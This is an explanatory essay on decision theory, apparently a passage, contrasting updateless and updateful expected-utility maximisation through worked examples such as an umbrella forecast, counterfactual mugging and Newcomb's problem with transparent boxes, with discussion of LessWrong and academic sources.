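# Judging a decision procedure by its designer's preferences or by the agent's updated beliefs

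## Two ways to maximise expected utility

Decision theory studies what an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's utility (a number for how good the outcome is) by its probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the highest total. Probabilities change as the agent learns, so the best option may change too, and the rule does not specify which probabilities to use.

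This becomes a practical question when one party writes the rule and another acts on it. An agent's designer is whoever fixes in advance how the agent will decide. A programmer can be a designer, and so can a person who resolves on Sunday how to behave on Monday, with the later self as the agent. The designer fixes a decision procedure, which is the rule or algorithm the agent uses to get from what it knows to an act. A criterion of rightness, by contrast, is a claim about what makes an act rational, whether or not anyone deliberates by it. A chess coach can teach beginners never to bring the queen out early without believing that every early queen move is a mistake. Similarly, a good argument for building an agent in a certain way does not by itself show that each of the agent's acts is rational.

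The designer starts from a prior, the probabilities somebody holds before a given observation. The agent then observes o and updates, replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on o. A policy π is a plan that assigns an act π(o) to every observation o the agent might make. U stands for utility and E for expectation. "Maximise expected utility" can mean two things.

The policy reading: by the prior, choose the policy π with the highest E[U | π].

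The act reading: after observing o, choose the act a with the highest E[U | o, a].

The policy with the highest expected utility under the first formula is the ex ante optimal policy ("ex ante" is Latin for "beforehand"), and an agent that always follows it is updateless. An agent that follows the second formula is updateful. An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, since a policy can assign different acts to different observations. Unlike an updateful agent, it also counts worlds that the observation has ruled out when it calculates expected utility.

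Both formulas contain a vertical bar, read "given", and decision theorists disagree about what it should mean for an act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes it literally, so the best act is the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's taking it. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act causes. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the causal value of an act A as U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K), where each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. Functional decision theory (FDT) has the agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Wolfgang Schwarz reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* that its proponents Yudkowsky and Soares measure the rationality of a pattern of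 behaviour by how good the pattern is for the agent. This is close to the standard a designer would use.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate the difference with two identical deterministic agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent that follows CDT assigns probability p to its copy cooperating. Its own act has no causal effect on the copy, so it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, and it defects whatever p is. An agent that follows EDT or FDT expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, because the copies always act alike, so it cooperates. Neither agent observes anything here, so the disagreement doesn't come from updating. Timing still matters. Soares and Fallenstein point out that someone who could reprogram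 one agent after the copying would do best to make it defect, but someone writing the algorithm before the copying should not make it follow CDT.

### Why the readings usually agree

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 and the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. Carrying an umbrella lowers utility by 1, getting wet lowers it by 4, and nobody with an umbrella gets wet.

On the act reading, the agent sees the forecast before choosing. A forecast of rain has probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The probability of rain after that forecast is 0.24/0.38, about 0.63, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of about 2.5, compared with a loss of 1 for carrying it. After a dry forecast, the probability of rain is 0.06/0.62, about 0.10, and the expected loss from leaving the umbrella falls to about 0.39. The agent should therefore carry the umbrella only when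 the forecast is for rain.

On the policy reading, the designer compares whole plans before any forecast arrives. Always carrying has an expected loss of 1, and never carrying has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Carrying only when rain is forecast loses 1 unit in the 38% of cases with that forecast and 4 units in the 6% of cases where rain follows a dry forecast, for an expected loss of 0.62. Carrying only on a dry forecast has an expected loss of 1.58. The designer therefore chooses to carry only when rain is forecast, which is the plan the updateful agent would have followed anyway.

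The agreement is no accident of the numbers. In full generality, the prior expected utility of a policy is

E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) · E[U | o, π], summed over all observations o.

Now make two assumptions: the chance of each observation is the same under every policy, and the payoff after o depends on the policy only through the act at o. The sum then becomes

E[U | π] = Σ P(o) · E[U | o, π(o)].

Each term now depends only on the act chosen after its own observation. Improving that act cannot make any other term worse, so the best policy consists of the best act after each observation, and one can find it one observation at a time. The factor P(o) changes how much a term contributes to the total but not which act is best within it, unless P(o) is zero. In that case the term vanishes, and the policy reading permits any act after that observation.

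When an agent moves several times, the payoff after today's observation may depend on what it does tomorrow. The pseudonymous AlephNeil, in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), notes that updating still works in a finite game against nature if the player forgets nothing. The player solves the last decision first and reasons backwards. If the utilities of the separate moves add up, the player can solve each information state (everything the player knows at that point) as its own problem, without reasoning backwards.

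Philosophers discuss the same expectation under the name of dynamic consistency. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* formulates it as the claim that an agent could rationally settle on a plan in advance if and only if it could rationally carry the plan out step by step. Schwarz writes that one might expect this to hold for an agent that updates by conditionalisation, knows that it does, knows that it will choose rationally at each point, and keeps the same preferences between possible worlds throughout. These conditions all concern the agent. The two assumptions behind the sum above also concern the agent's surroundings, so they can fail even for an agent that updates and chooses rationally.

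### What pulls them apart

The agent's environment may contain a predictor, often called "Omega" in the literature, that forecasts what the agent would do and sets the payoffs accordingly. According to *Updateless decision theories*, an article on the reference site Arbital, the two principles yield identical policies in normal problems but may yield different ones in some problems with predictors. The article frames the difference in terms of fairness. An updateful theory can be said to do well only where payoffs depend on the agent's behaviour given the inputs it actually received, while an updateless theory also addresses problems where payoffs depend on its behaviour given inputs it never receives.

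Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the probability of an observation depends on the agent's policy. An AI that trades on the stock market assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI perfectly. The researcher will send the AI a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the AI would pay on receiving the message, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The message also explains this scheme.

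An AI built to pay receives the message 99.6% of the time and loses $100 million. In the remaining 0.4% it gets no message and loses $150 million to the scandal, so its expected loss is $100.2 million. An AI built to refuse loses money only if there is a scandal, and its expected loss is $0.6 million, so the designer prefers it. An AI that has received the message and reasons by EDT pays, because it loses $100 million given that it pays, when there is no scandal, and $150 million given that it refuses, when there is one. An updateful agent that follows CDT agrees with the designer and refuses, because paying does not affect whether there is a scandal. When an assumption fails, the designer and the agent may therefore disagree, but they don't have to, and whether they do can depend on how the agent understands "given".

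A predictor can also make the payoff after one observation depend on what the agent would do after another, without changing the probability of either observation. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks the agent for money if a coin lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor pays the agent, but only if it expected the agent to hand over the money after the losing toss. The expected utility term for the winning toss then depends on the act after the losing toss, so the sum no longer splits into terms that each depend on the act after a single observation.

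The two readings can give different answers even without a predictor if the agent makes one choice at several points that it cannot tell apart. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, who passes two motorway exits and cannot tell which one he is at. He would do the same thing at both, and what he does at the first determines whether he reaches the second. To update, the agent needs a self-locating belief, which is about who, where or when it is within a world rather than which world is actual. "Given o" no longer identifies a single moment of choice, and it is unclear how much of the outcome the agent should credit to the choice it is making now.

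AlephNeil argues that this difficulty and the one about predictors are the same. Suppose there is no difference in principle between an agent and an automaton that works exactly as it does. Then a predictor that runs a model of the agent contains another point at which the agent chooses, in the same information state, and one can redraw the problem without the predictor. This simplifies the mathematics, but the premise is contestable. Someone who denies that a model's output is *their* choice will see a real difference between forgetting where one is and facing a good forecaster. Similarly, *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, treats ordinary expected utility maximisation as the special case of updateless choice with a single player who never forgets.

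Designer and agent can also disagree, even in ordinary situations, because they start from different priors. In the umbrella example, suppose the designer gives rain a probability of 0.3 and the agent gives it 0.05. After a forecast of rain, the agent correctly updates to 0.04/0.23, or about 0.17. It then estimates an expected loss of about 0.70 from leaving the umbrella at home, less than the loss of 1 from carrying it, so it never carries the umbrella. This is also the best policy by the agent's own prior, with an expected loss of 0.20 against 0.27 for following the forecast. By the designer's prior, never carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of 1.2, while following the forecast has an expected loss of 0.62.

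Both readings give the same answer here for any one prior, so the disagreement is about whose prior to use, not about updating. With these costs, any agent that starts with a probability of rain below 1 in 13 will ignore the forecast. Telling the agent to be updateless would not help if it worked out the best policy from its own prior.

### A small formal model

Much of the confusion in this area comes from descriptions that leave unclear what depends on what. Benja's *SUDT* (2014), a post that introduces a "simple" updateless decision theory for toy problems, offers a compact remedy. A decision problem in the model consists of

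- a set of possible worlds ω, with a prior probability P(ω) for each;
- a set of situations s in which the agent might have to decide, where a situation includes all its sensory input and memories;
- for each situation, the acts available there;
- a set of outcomes, and a function g that gives the outcome g(ω, π) of following policy π in world ω;
- a utility u for each outcome.

Situations take the place of the observations above, and a policy assigns an available act to each situation. The agent should follow the policy π that maximises Σ P(ω) · u(g(ω, π)), summed over worlds ω. The umbrella example has four worlds and four policies, and the entries below are costs.

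| World | Probability | Always carry | Never carry | Carry if forecast is rain | Carry if forecast is dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, forecast rain | 0.24 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Rain, forecast dry | 0.06 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Dry, forecast rain | 0.14 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dry, forecast dry | 0.56 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected cost | | 1 | 1.2 | 0.62 | 1.58 |

The function g takes the whole policy as its input. In the umbrella case, the only entry of the policy that matters in each world is the one for that world's forecast. With a predictor, g can also depend on the entry for a situation that never arises in that world, and the model covers this without additions. But the model does not record which situations arise in which worlds. Benja remarks that this makes it hard to see why anyone would object to the updateless answer. The act reading cannot be stated in the model unless such a record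 is added. The formalism is therefore a convenient way to compute the designer's choice, but it would be unfair to treat its neatness as an argument that the agent should agree.

The model fixes the worlds and their probabilities from the start, so it assumes that every coin toss comes before every act. This restriction is mild. If a toss depends on what the agent does, each world can specify how the toss would come out under each policy, and g can look up the relevant entry.

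Another, more basic objection in the comments concerns an agent that does not care about worlds it knows it is not in. Suppose every outcome in worlds without o has the same utility c. The prior expected utility of a policy is then P(o) · E[U | o, π(o)] + (1 − P(o)) · c, and the policy that maximises it chooses the best act given o. An updateless agent with these preferences therefore behaves like an updateful one. The model counts against updating only if the agent cares what happens in worlds it has ruled out.

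Benja replied that an agent's values are part of the problem statement and that a decision theory should not be used to correct them. He added that the rewriting does not always reproduce updating. When the agent's choice affects whether it exists to observe anything, P(o) varies with the act, and the arbitrary number c influences the decision. That seems right, and it limits how far one can dismiss the conflict as a matter of taste. The commenter's main point still holds when P(o) is fixed.

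### Where the policy view came from

The updateless approach emerged on LessWrong in 2009. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging on 19 March and Wei Dai published his proposal on 13 August. Arbital credits both men with inventing the approach. Dai's post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), did not yet use the name updateless decision theory (UDT).

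Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It represents the universe as a program, or a list of candidate programs, in which S may run in several places. To evaluate an output Y, it works out what would follow logically if S returned Y on input X, including the effects on any other program that simulates or predicts S. This requires probabilities for mathematical facts, which Dai leaves to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and acknowledges as an open problem.

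The procedure does no explicit updating. The algorithm can ignore any candidate program that never runs S on X and does not otherwise depend on the output, because such a program contributes the same amount to every option. This is another way to see the agreement result, which Dai illustrates with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI must state a probability that the next ball is red, and it is scored logarithmically for accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, as an ordinary Bayesian would: 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red, and 3/8 after two.

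*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) compares Dai's original proposal, UDT1, with his later revision, UDT1.1. UDT1 chooses outputs one input at a time. When it receives X, it picks the output Y with the highest expected utility. UDT1.1 picks the best complete mapping f from inputs to outputs before considering X, then returns f(X).

Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and can ask for $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same request after the other result. If a UDT1 agent is confident that it would ask for $10 after tails, then asking for $10 is also its best output after heads, and the same reasoning holds the other way round. It can therefore end up asking for $10 both times. The revised version, UDT1.1, compares whole mappings from results to requests, so it asks for $20 both times. The policy formula E[U | π] corresponds to UDT1.1.

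In the discussion under Dai's post, a commenter proposed an even simpler rule for an AI, "do what my creator would want me to do". On receiving X, the AI imagines that its creator had the time and computing power to write a giant table with the best output for every possible input, and it returns the entry for X. The commenter observed that such an AI pays in counterfactual mugging, since paying maximised the creator's expected utility at the time of coding. But the entries depend on what the creator believed when writing the table, so an AI that follows it inherits the creator's prior, including any mistakes.

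## Paying for a gain in a world that did not happen: counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov describes a visit from Omega, a predictor with a reputation for complete honesty. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and it asks the reader for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given the reader $10,000, but only if the reader would have paid the $100 on tails, which it can predict without asking. Nothing else depends on the answer, and Omega will never come back.

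| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss | Value once tails is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent can no longer gain the $10,000, so paying only loses $100. Maximising expected utility therefore favours paying if the rule is applied to policies before the toss, but refusing if it is applied to the act after tails.

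Nesov rules out two easy reasons to pay. First, the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so it can't have signed a contract in advance to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. Such a contract would have made paying the cheaper option even after tails. Second, the coin is deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a truly random coin would land heads in some branches of reality, and the agent could reason that its $100 earns $10,000 for its counterparts there. Nesov's coin lands tails in practically all branches, so almost no counterparts would benefit. He asks whether giving up the money for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning.

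The idea is slightly older than the post. A comment on the post points to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, which describes an earlier version by someone named Korff.

LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that agents using the standard theories, CDT and EDT, refuse to pay, while a UDT agent pays. The CDT agent refuses because paying causes nothing good. The EDT agent refuses because, given tails, an agent that pays is $100 poorer than one that doesn't. In the stock-market example, the EDT agent paid because paying was evidence that there was no scandal. Here the agent already knows how the coin landed, so its act is not evidence about anything that affects its payoff. The designer therefore objects to the fact that the agent updates at all, whichever of the two theories it uses.

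Intuitions about the case depend on how it is presented. According to an entry on LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such offers. That seems plausible, but regular offers change the problem. If paying today makes Omega expect payment tomorrow, paying has an ordinary causal benefit and CDT can recommend it too, so agreement about the repeated game is weak evidence about Nesov's single offer.

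A commenter on Nesov's post gives a more everyday version. A company sells lottery tickets at $100 each, with one prize of $10,000, and brings the last two unsold tickets to your street while you are out. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Should you pay him back? The ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it, and several readers thought they would owe him the $100. It is easier to agree to pay Bob than Omega because you have a friendship with Bob to look after, and because nothing in the story makes your prize, had the ticket won, depend on your willingness to repay him after a loss.

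### The builder's argument

Suppose the agent is a machine and its builder will receive whatever it earns. Let ε be the probability the builder assigns to the machine one day being in Omega's game. A machine that pays adds $4,950 × ε to the builder's expected earnings, while one that refuses adds nothing, so the builder should program it to pay for any ε above zero.

The same reasoning applies whenever payoffs depend only on what the agent would do in various circumstances. The builder can then do no better than to build an agent that follows the ex ante optimal policy. Because the builder has to write the program now, the program must rank acts by the probabilities available now.

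The condition about payoffs is needed because no choice of policy can protect an agent from a being that responds to how the agent decides rather than to what it does. One commenter on the original post jokes about such a being, which kills your family unless you are an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist".

The builder's preference for paying survives large changes to the numbers. If the prior probability of tails is q, the paying policy is worth

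$10,000 × (1 − q) − $100 × q,

which is positive as long as q is below 100/101, or about 99%. At q = 0.9 it is still worth $910. Omega need not be a perfect predictor either. Suppose it forecasts correctly with probability r, whatever the agent's policy. With a fair coin, paying beats refusing by $5,000 × (2r − 1) − $50, so any r above 0.505 is enough. A forecaster hardly better than chance would do, because the prize is a hundred times the payment.

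Two programming tasks illustrate the same disagreement without Omega. In the first, you submit a program that prints 0 or 1, and printing 1 costs you $100. In the second, printing 1 gains you $10,000 or loses you $100 with equal probability, and printing 0 does nothing. Nobody disputes that the first program should print 0 and the second should print 1. The builder faces the second task. The agent that has seen tails appears to face the first, but it is running the program that the builder submitted for the second.

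All this assumes that Omega is the only predictor worth planning for. Caspian, a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging*, invents "No-mega", who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Caspian then imagines a box that contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. For someone about to open the box, Nesov's figures make a policy of paying Omega worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

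Yudkowsky replied that he would collect No-mega's money only if the prediction was about what he would do *knowing* about No-mega. This is a fair point about policies, which can assign different acts depending on whether the agent knows about No-mega. But it doesn't help an agent that knows about both Omega and No-mega and has to choose one answer for Omega.

An updateless agent cannot dismiss No-mega on the ground that Omega has actually turned up, because that would be updating. It needs a prior that already favoured Omega. Some commenters propose a prior in which every being that rewards refusal is matched by an equally likely being that rewards payment, so the two cancel and only Omega's offer is left to consider. They may be right, but this is an assumption about the prior, and the builder has to make it before the argument for paying can start.

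### What the paying agent is doing

The builder's motive is easy to understand, but the agent's is much harder, because it hands over $100 knowing that it will get nothing back. One defender of updateless choice describes three motives the agent could have.

On one account, the agent regards all possible worlds as equally real, differing only in the weight that the builder's prior gave them. The agent acts in all of them at once, and accepts a small loss in the tails world for a large gain in the heads world.

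On an intermediate account, the agent believes that only one world is actual and learns which one, but it cares about the merely possible worlds as much as before. After paying, it is glad that Omega gave it $10,000 in a world that never came about.

On the account at the other extreme, the agent cares only about whether its act in the actual world is right, not about the act's consequences. The right act is the one that scores highest on a fixed function that the builder put into the agent. Calculating the score involves worlds where the coin lands heads, but to the agent these are just steps in the calculation. This agent resembles a deontologist, who judges acts by whether they conform to a rule and not by their results.

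The accounts interpret a single algorithm, so they never differ about what the agent does. They differ about whether it is still maximising anything.

If all worlds are equally real, paying is plainly justified, because it maximises the weighted sum of utility over them. But the weights are then odd probabilities, since they cannot express uncertainty about which world is real and must instead measure how much each world counts. This view is also harder to defend when a mathematical fact replaces the coin toss, because a world in which that fact is different is impossible.

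The intermediate account keeps the same sum but needs two sets of numbers: beliefs, which change with the evidence, and degrees of concern, which do not. The agent maximises using its degrees of concern, and its updated beliefs have no direct role in ranking its policies. A critic asked how this differs from the first account, apart from putting a label on one world, since the agent never uses the label in choosing. The label does at least let us say that the agent has learned something.

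The deontological account gives a more natural picture of learning, because worlds that the evidence rules out no longer count. But it makes maximising almost too easy. If the agent's utility consists in having done the right thing, the agent can lose dollars to Omega but not utility, because whatever it chooses gets the top score. Wei Dai asked why we should learn anything about updateless agents in particular from a description that fits any agent. One could equally say that a program that adds one to its input does so because that is the right thing to do.

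The reply was that most agents have a better interpretation, in which we explain what they do by what they expect to happen in the actual world, and that we cannot explain the payer this way. This is reasonable, but it is a large concession. The numbers in the fixed function are the builder's past forecasts, and the builder chose the function to earn more. On this account, the builder maximises expected utility in the ordinary sense, and the agent carries out the result.

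A more technical worry is that the payer may not maximise expected utility. *Independence*, one of the standard axioms behind expected utility, requires that someone who prefers N to P also prefers a coin toss between N and M to a coin toss between P and M. Let N be keeping the $100, P be paying it, and M be whatever happens on heads. N is better than P when the two are compared by themselves, but the updateless agent prefers the gamble that contains P.

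Describing the outcomes fully removes the apparent violation, because M is $10,000 for an agent that pays and nothing for one that refuses, so the two gambles do not share a component. But the agent can then no longer evaluate what happens on tails separately from what happens on heads, and some participants in the debate think that the usual arguments for having a utility function rely on this separation. They suggest that an agent that never stops caring about excluded worlds has less reason to maximise expected utility.

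Nesov raised a different problem for the three accounts. They all start from worlds with fixed probabilities, but in Wei Dai's original proposal the agent's utility function covers all the worlds together. It takes a list of histories (E₁, E₂, …), one for each world-program, and assigns a single number to the list. The probabilities that the agent calculates are about something else, namely how those programs would run if it gave a certain output, and these do vary with its choice. Only in a special case does the utility function reduce to a weighted sum,

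U(E₁, E₂, …) = Σ pr(Pᵢ) · uᵢ(Eᵢ),

where pr(Pᵢ) is the fixed weight of program Pᵢ and uᵢ is the utility of its history alone. Dai's condition for this is that what the agent prefers in one program does not depend on what happens in another. The defender accepted the criticism and restricted the three accounts to this special case.

The builder's argument for paying needs a weighted sum over worlds as well as a prior. An agent that wants the worst-off world to do as well as possible refuses to pay even though it has not updated on anything, because paying leaves its worst world at −$100 and refusing leaves it at $0.

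### Designers update too

Suppose the designer will receive the agent's earnings and sees the coin land tails. Paying now means $100 less for the designer, so a designer who maximises expected utility by current beliefs would make the agent refuse if possible. This complicates the natural description of the case as a conflict between a designer who wants the money paid and an agent who would rather keep it.

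So the designer and the agent agree before the toss, and they agree after it if both have seen the result. They disagree only when they have different information. This looks like a disagreement between two people because we usually imagine the designer before the toss and the agent after it, but the same disagreement arises when the designer is the agent's own earlier self.

With only partial information, the designer turns against paying only when almost certain that the coin landed tails. If an informant reports the result correctly 90% of the time, whichever way the coin fell, then after a report of tails the designer's probability of tails is 0.9, and the paying policy is still worth $910. If the informant is 99% reliable, the policy is worth $1 after the same report.

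Omega pays on heads only if it predicts that it would get its $100 on tails. If the designer would press the switch after seeing tails, Omega predicts that it would not get the money, and it pays nothing on heads. A designer who keeps control of the agent and uses it sensibly at each moment therefore has an expected gain of $0, while one who gives up control beforehand has an expected gain of $4,950. Calling the agent updateless does not secure the larger sum if an updateful designer can still overrule it, because Omega also predicts what the designer would do, and from Omega's point of view the two are one agent.

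This weakens a common defense of paying, which appeals to the kind of person one wants to be. A commenter on the original post imagines Omega announcing that the coin fell heads and that you would have had $10,000 if you had been someone who pays. You would wish you were that sort of person, and the commenter argues that if you want to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y, you had better do X when Y arrives. But only someone who has seen heads, or has not seen the coin, has that wish. Someone who has seen tails needs a reason to act on a preference they held earlier, or would have held if asked. Whether an act is rational because it comes from a good disposition is a separate question, which Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes raises more directly.

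### Caring only about the world one is in

The most serious objection to paying is about what the agent values. The argument for paying depends on valuing the $10,000 the agent would have received if the coin had landed heads. An agent that knows the coin landed tails may not value that money, because it may care only about the world it is in, or only about the self it finds itself to be.

On this view, the claim that payers do better on average assumes what is in dispute, which is whether the heads world should count in the average. Defenders of paying reply that anyone considering the problem is thinking ahead, since the purpose of decision theory is to work out in advance how to act. At that stage, they say, both results are still possible and paying is the better plan. The critic can answer that Nesov's agent did no such planning. It is already facing Omega, and it needs a reason to adopt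 a planner's point of view that it never had.

Neither side's argument here should persuade the other. The defender of paying is right about anyone choosing a decision procedure, and the critic is right that someone asked for $100 after tails is in a different position.

One can write the objection into the agent's utility function. As the previous section showed, an agent that gives the same utility to every outcome in the worlds its observations exclude chooses as if it had updated. Such an agent refuses to pay Omega even if it is updateless. The designer, who would have collected on heads, still wants it to pay, but the designer and the agent now disagree about what is valuable rather than about whether to update.

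How convincing this is depends on whether such values are selfish. Money makes them look selfish, so it helps to change the stakes. In the version Benja prefers in *SUDT*, the coin had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and it has landed heads. If the agent now chooses H, Omega creates a friendly AI, which brings about a very good future for humanity. If the agent chooses T, Omega destroys the world. On tails, Omega would have predicted this choice and destroyed the world if it expected H, or created the friendly AI if it expected T.

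A policy of choosing H saves humanity with probability 0.001, and a policy of choosing T saves it with probability 0.999. Any designer who wants humanity to survive would build the agent to choose T. But the agent has seen heads, so choosing T now is certain to kill everyone, including its designer.

The agent's reluctance here need not be selfish. Benja points out that even a completely selfless agent chooses H if it updates first and then does what is best for the world. An agent can be perfectly impartial between people and still refuse to count excluded worlds, because it thinks that only actual people need saving.

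In the comments, a reader gives the objection a more self-interested form with four outcomes. +Me and −Me are a good and a bad future in the world the agent inhabits, and +NotMe and −NotMe are the same in worlds it does not inhabit. If the agent is indifferent between the last two, it chooses H. The reader thinks it more realistic that people care somewhat about other worlds, only much less than about their own. By the prior, H is then better if

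0.001 × [u(+Me) − u(−Me)] > 0.999 × [u(+NotMe) − u(−NotMe)],

that is, if the agent cares more than 999 times as much about its own world. With a fair coin, caring slightly more would be enough. The long odds in Benja's version put much more pressure on a partial preference for one's own world than even odds would, though they put no pressure on total indifference to other worlds.

Benja had two answers to the objection. The first, described in the previous section, is that giving excluded worlds a constant utility fails to reproduce updating when the agent's choice affects whether it exists. The second concerns what he calls "l-zombies", versions of a person that exist as computations but that no one ever consciously experiences being. When the coin lands tails, the version of the agent that sees heads is an l-zombie. Omega's prediction still depends on what that version would choose, so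 its choice affects the real world. Benja asked himself whether he would stop caring about the real world if he turned out to be an l-zombie, and concluded that he definitely would not.

If that is right, even an agent that seems to see heads may not be in the heads world. The objecting reader partly accepted this, and imagined an agent that begins to suspect it is inside Omega's simulation and chooses T for the sake of the world outside. But this answer works only if an unconscious computation can occupy the agent's position and wonder where it is. Someone who denies this can be sure of being in the heads world because they are conscious. Benja acknowledged that his posts had not yet addressed whether updating could be reinterpreted as a feature of the agent's values.

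Wei Dai was less confident than Benja. In the same discussion, he wrote that he was not totally sure UDT gets counterfactual mugging right, because UDT is incompatible with ordinary selfishness. If you copy a UDT agent, both copies give the first copy the same weight relative to the second, whereas each copy of a typical selfish human cares more about itself. Dai thought that this kind of selfishness was closely related to the intuition in favour of H, and that it is hard to insist on UDT's answer until we know whether selfishness is a mistake.

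He had set out the problem earlier in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), which compares three ways to design a selfish agent. The first makes the agent's utility depend only on its own perceptions. The second gives it a utility function that contains, from the start, a detailed description of the individual it should favour. The third has the agent start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

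Agents of the first and third designs refuse to pay Omega. Dai describes them as not reflectively consistent, meaning that by their own standards they would want to replace their decision procedure. The second design avoids this problem, but humans are not born with descriptions of themselves in their brains. If people are selfish, their selfishness probably follows the first or third design, or once did.

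A comment under the post shows the instability without any counterfactual worlds. You are about to be copied, and one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand you have an even chance of being either, so you expect 0.5 units from the first option and 1 from the second, and you want the copy to choose the second. But if the copy cares only about its own pleasure, it chooses the first. Both copies are real, so a selfish agent cannot dismiss the conflict by saying that one of them doesn't exist.

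Dai points out that an AI of the third design, on discovering that its values shift like this, would freeze them as they are. A person might instead decide that the earlier changes were mistakes and rewind them, and someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish. After tails, an agent that freezes its values still doesn't care about the heads world and keeps the $100, while one that rewinds them to before the toss pays Omega. Dai leaves open which remedy is right, and whether people might reasonably keep their unstable values because they value having them.

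Another argument is meant to show that refusing is a mistake even for an agent that cares only about its own world. In a symmetric version of the game, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid after the other result. Either way, an agent that always pays gains $9,900 in its own world, while one that always refuses gains nothing.

Still, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the agent that sees heads and the agent that would have seen tails. Like the identical agents in the previous section, an updateful CDT agent refuses after either result, while an updateful EDT agent may well pay if it expects to answer alike after both. It is therefore unclear whether the case is evidence against updating or only against ignoring the correlation. One proposed remedy is to ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that the agent cannot assume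 its two answers match. An agent that pays after either result still gains $9,900 on heads or $9,800 on tails.

In the symmetric game, the agent gets compensation in the world where it pays, but in Nesov's original game it gets nothing back on tails. An agent that cares only about its own world can therefore consistently pay in the symmetric game and refuse in the original.

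## Which agent to build and which act is rational: Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging never receives the money its policy was meant to earn. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, however, an agent that follows the designer's preferred policy usually ends up rich and gives up only a small sum it can see in front of it.

The agent faces two glass boxes and may take both or only the large one. The small box holds $1,000, and the large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent arrived, a predictor forecast what the agent would do if it saw that the large box was full. The predictor put in the million if it expected the agent to take only the large box, and put in nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Its forecasts are right 99% of the time, whatever the agent's policy. The agent now sees that the large box is full.

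A complete policy also covers the case where the large box is empty, so there are four.

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Chance of finding it full | Expected value before looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Take the small box | 99% | $990,010 |
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the small box | 1% | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | 1% | $10,010 |

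The best policy leaves the small box when the million is visible, and its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The best policy that takes both boxes when the million is visible has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. But once the agent has seen the million, it gets $1,000,000 by leaving the small box and $1,001,000 by taking both.

The designer would still prefer an agent that leaves the small box if the predictor were less accurate. If the forecasts are right with probability r, the expected gain from a policy of leaving the small box, rather than taking both, is $1,999,000 × r − $1,000,000, which is positive for any r above about 50.03%.

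Unlike in counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy here affects how likely each observation is. An agent disposed to leave the small box sees a full large box 99 times as often as one disposed to take both.

In the older version, the large box is opaque and the predictor simply forecasts whether the agent will take one box or both. CDT takes both, because that adds $1,000 whatever the large box contains. EDT takes only the large box, because the agent can then expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. When the boxes are transparent, EDT also takes both, because the agent can see the million, so its act is no longer evidence about whether the money is there, and taking both gains it $1,000. UDT and FDT take only the large box in both versions.

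The objection that an agent may care only about its own world also works differently here. Suppose an agent assigns the same value, c dollars, to every outcome in which the large box is empty. Under the prior, leaving the small box is worth $990,000 + 0.01c and taking both is worth $10,010 + 0.99c, so the agent leaves the small box whenever c is below about $999,990. To take both, it would have to be not only indifferent among the excluded outcomes but also about as happy to find the large box empty as to find the million.

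### Two questions and two answers

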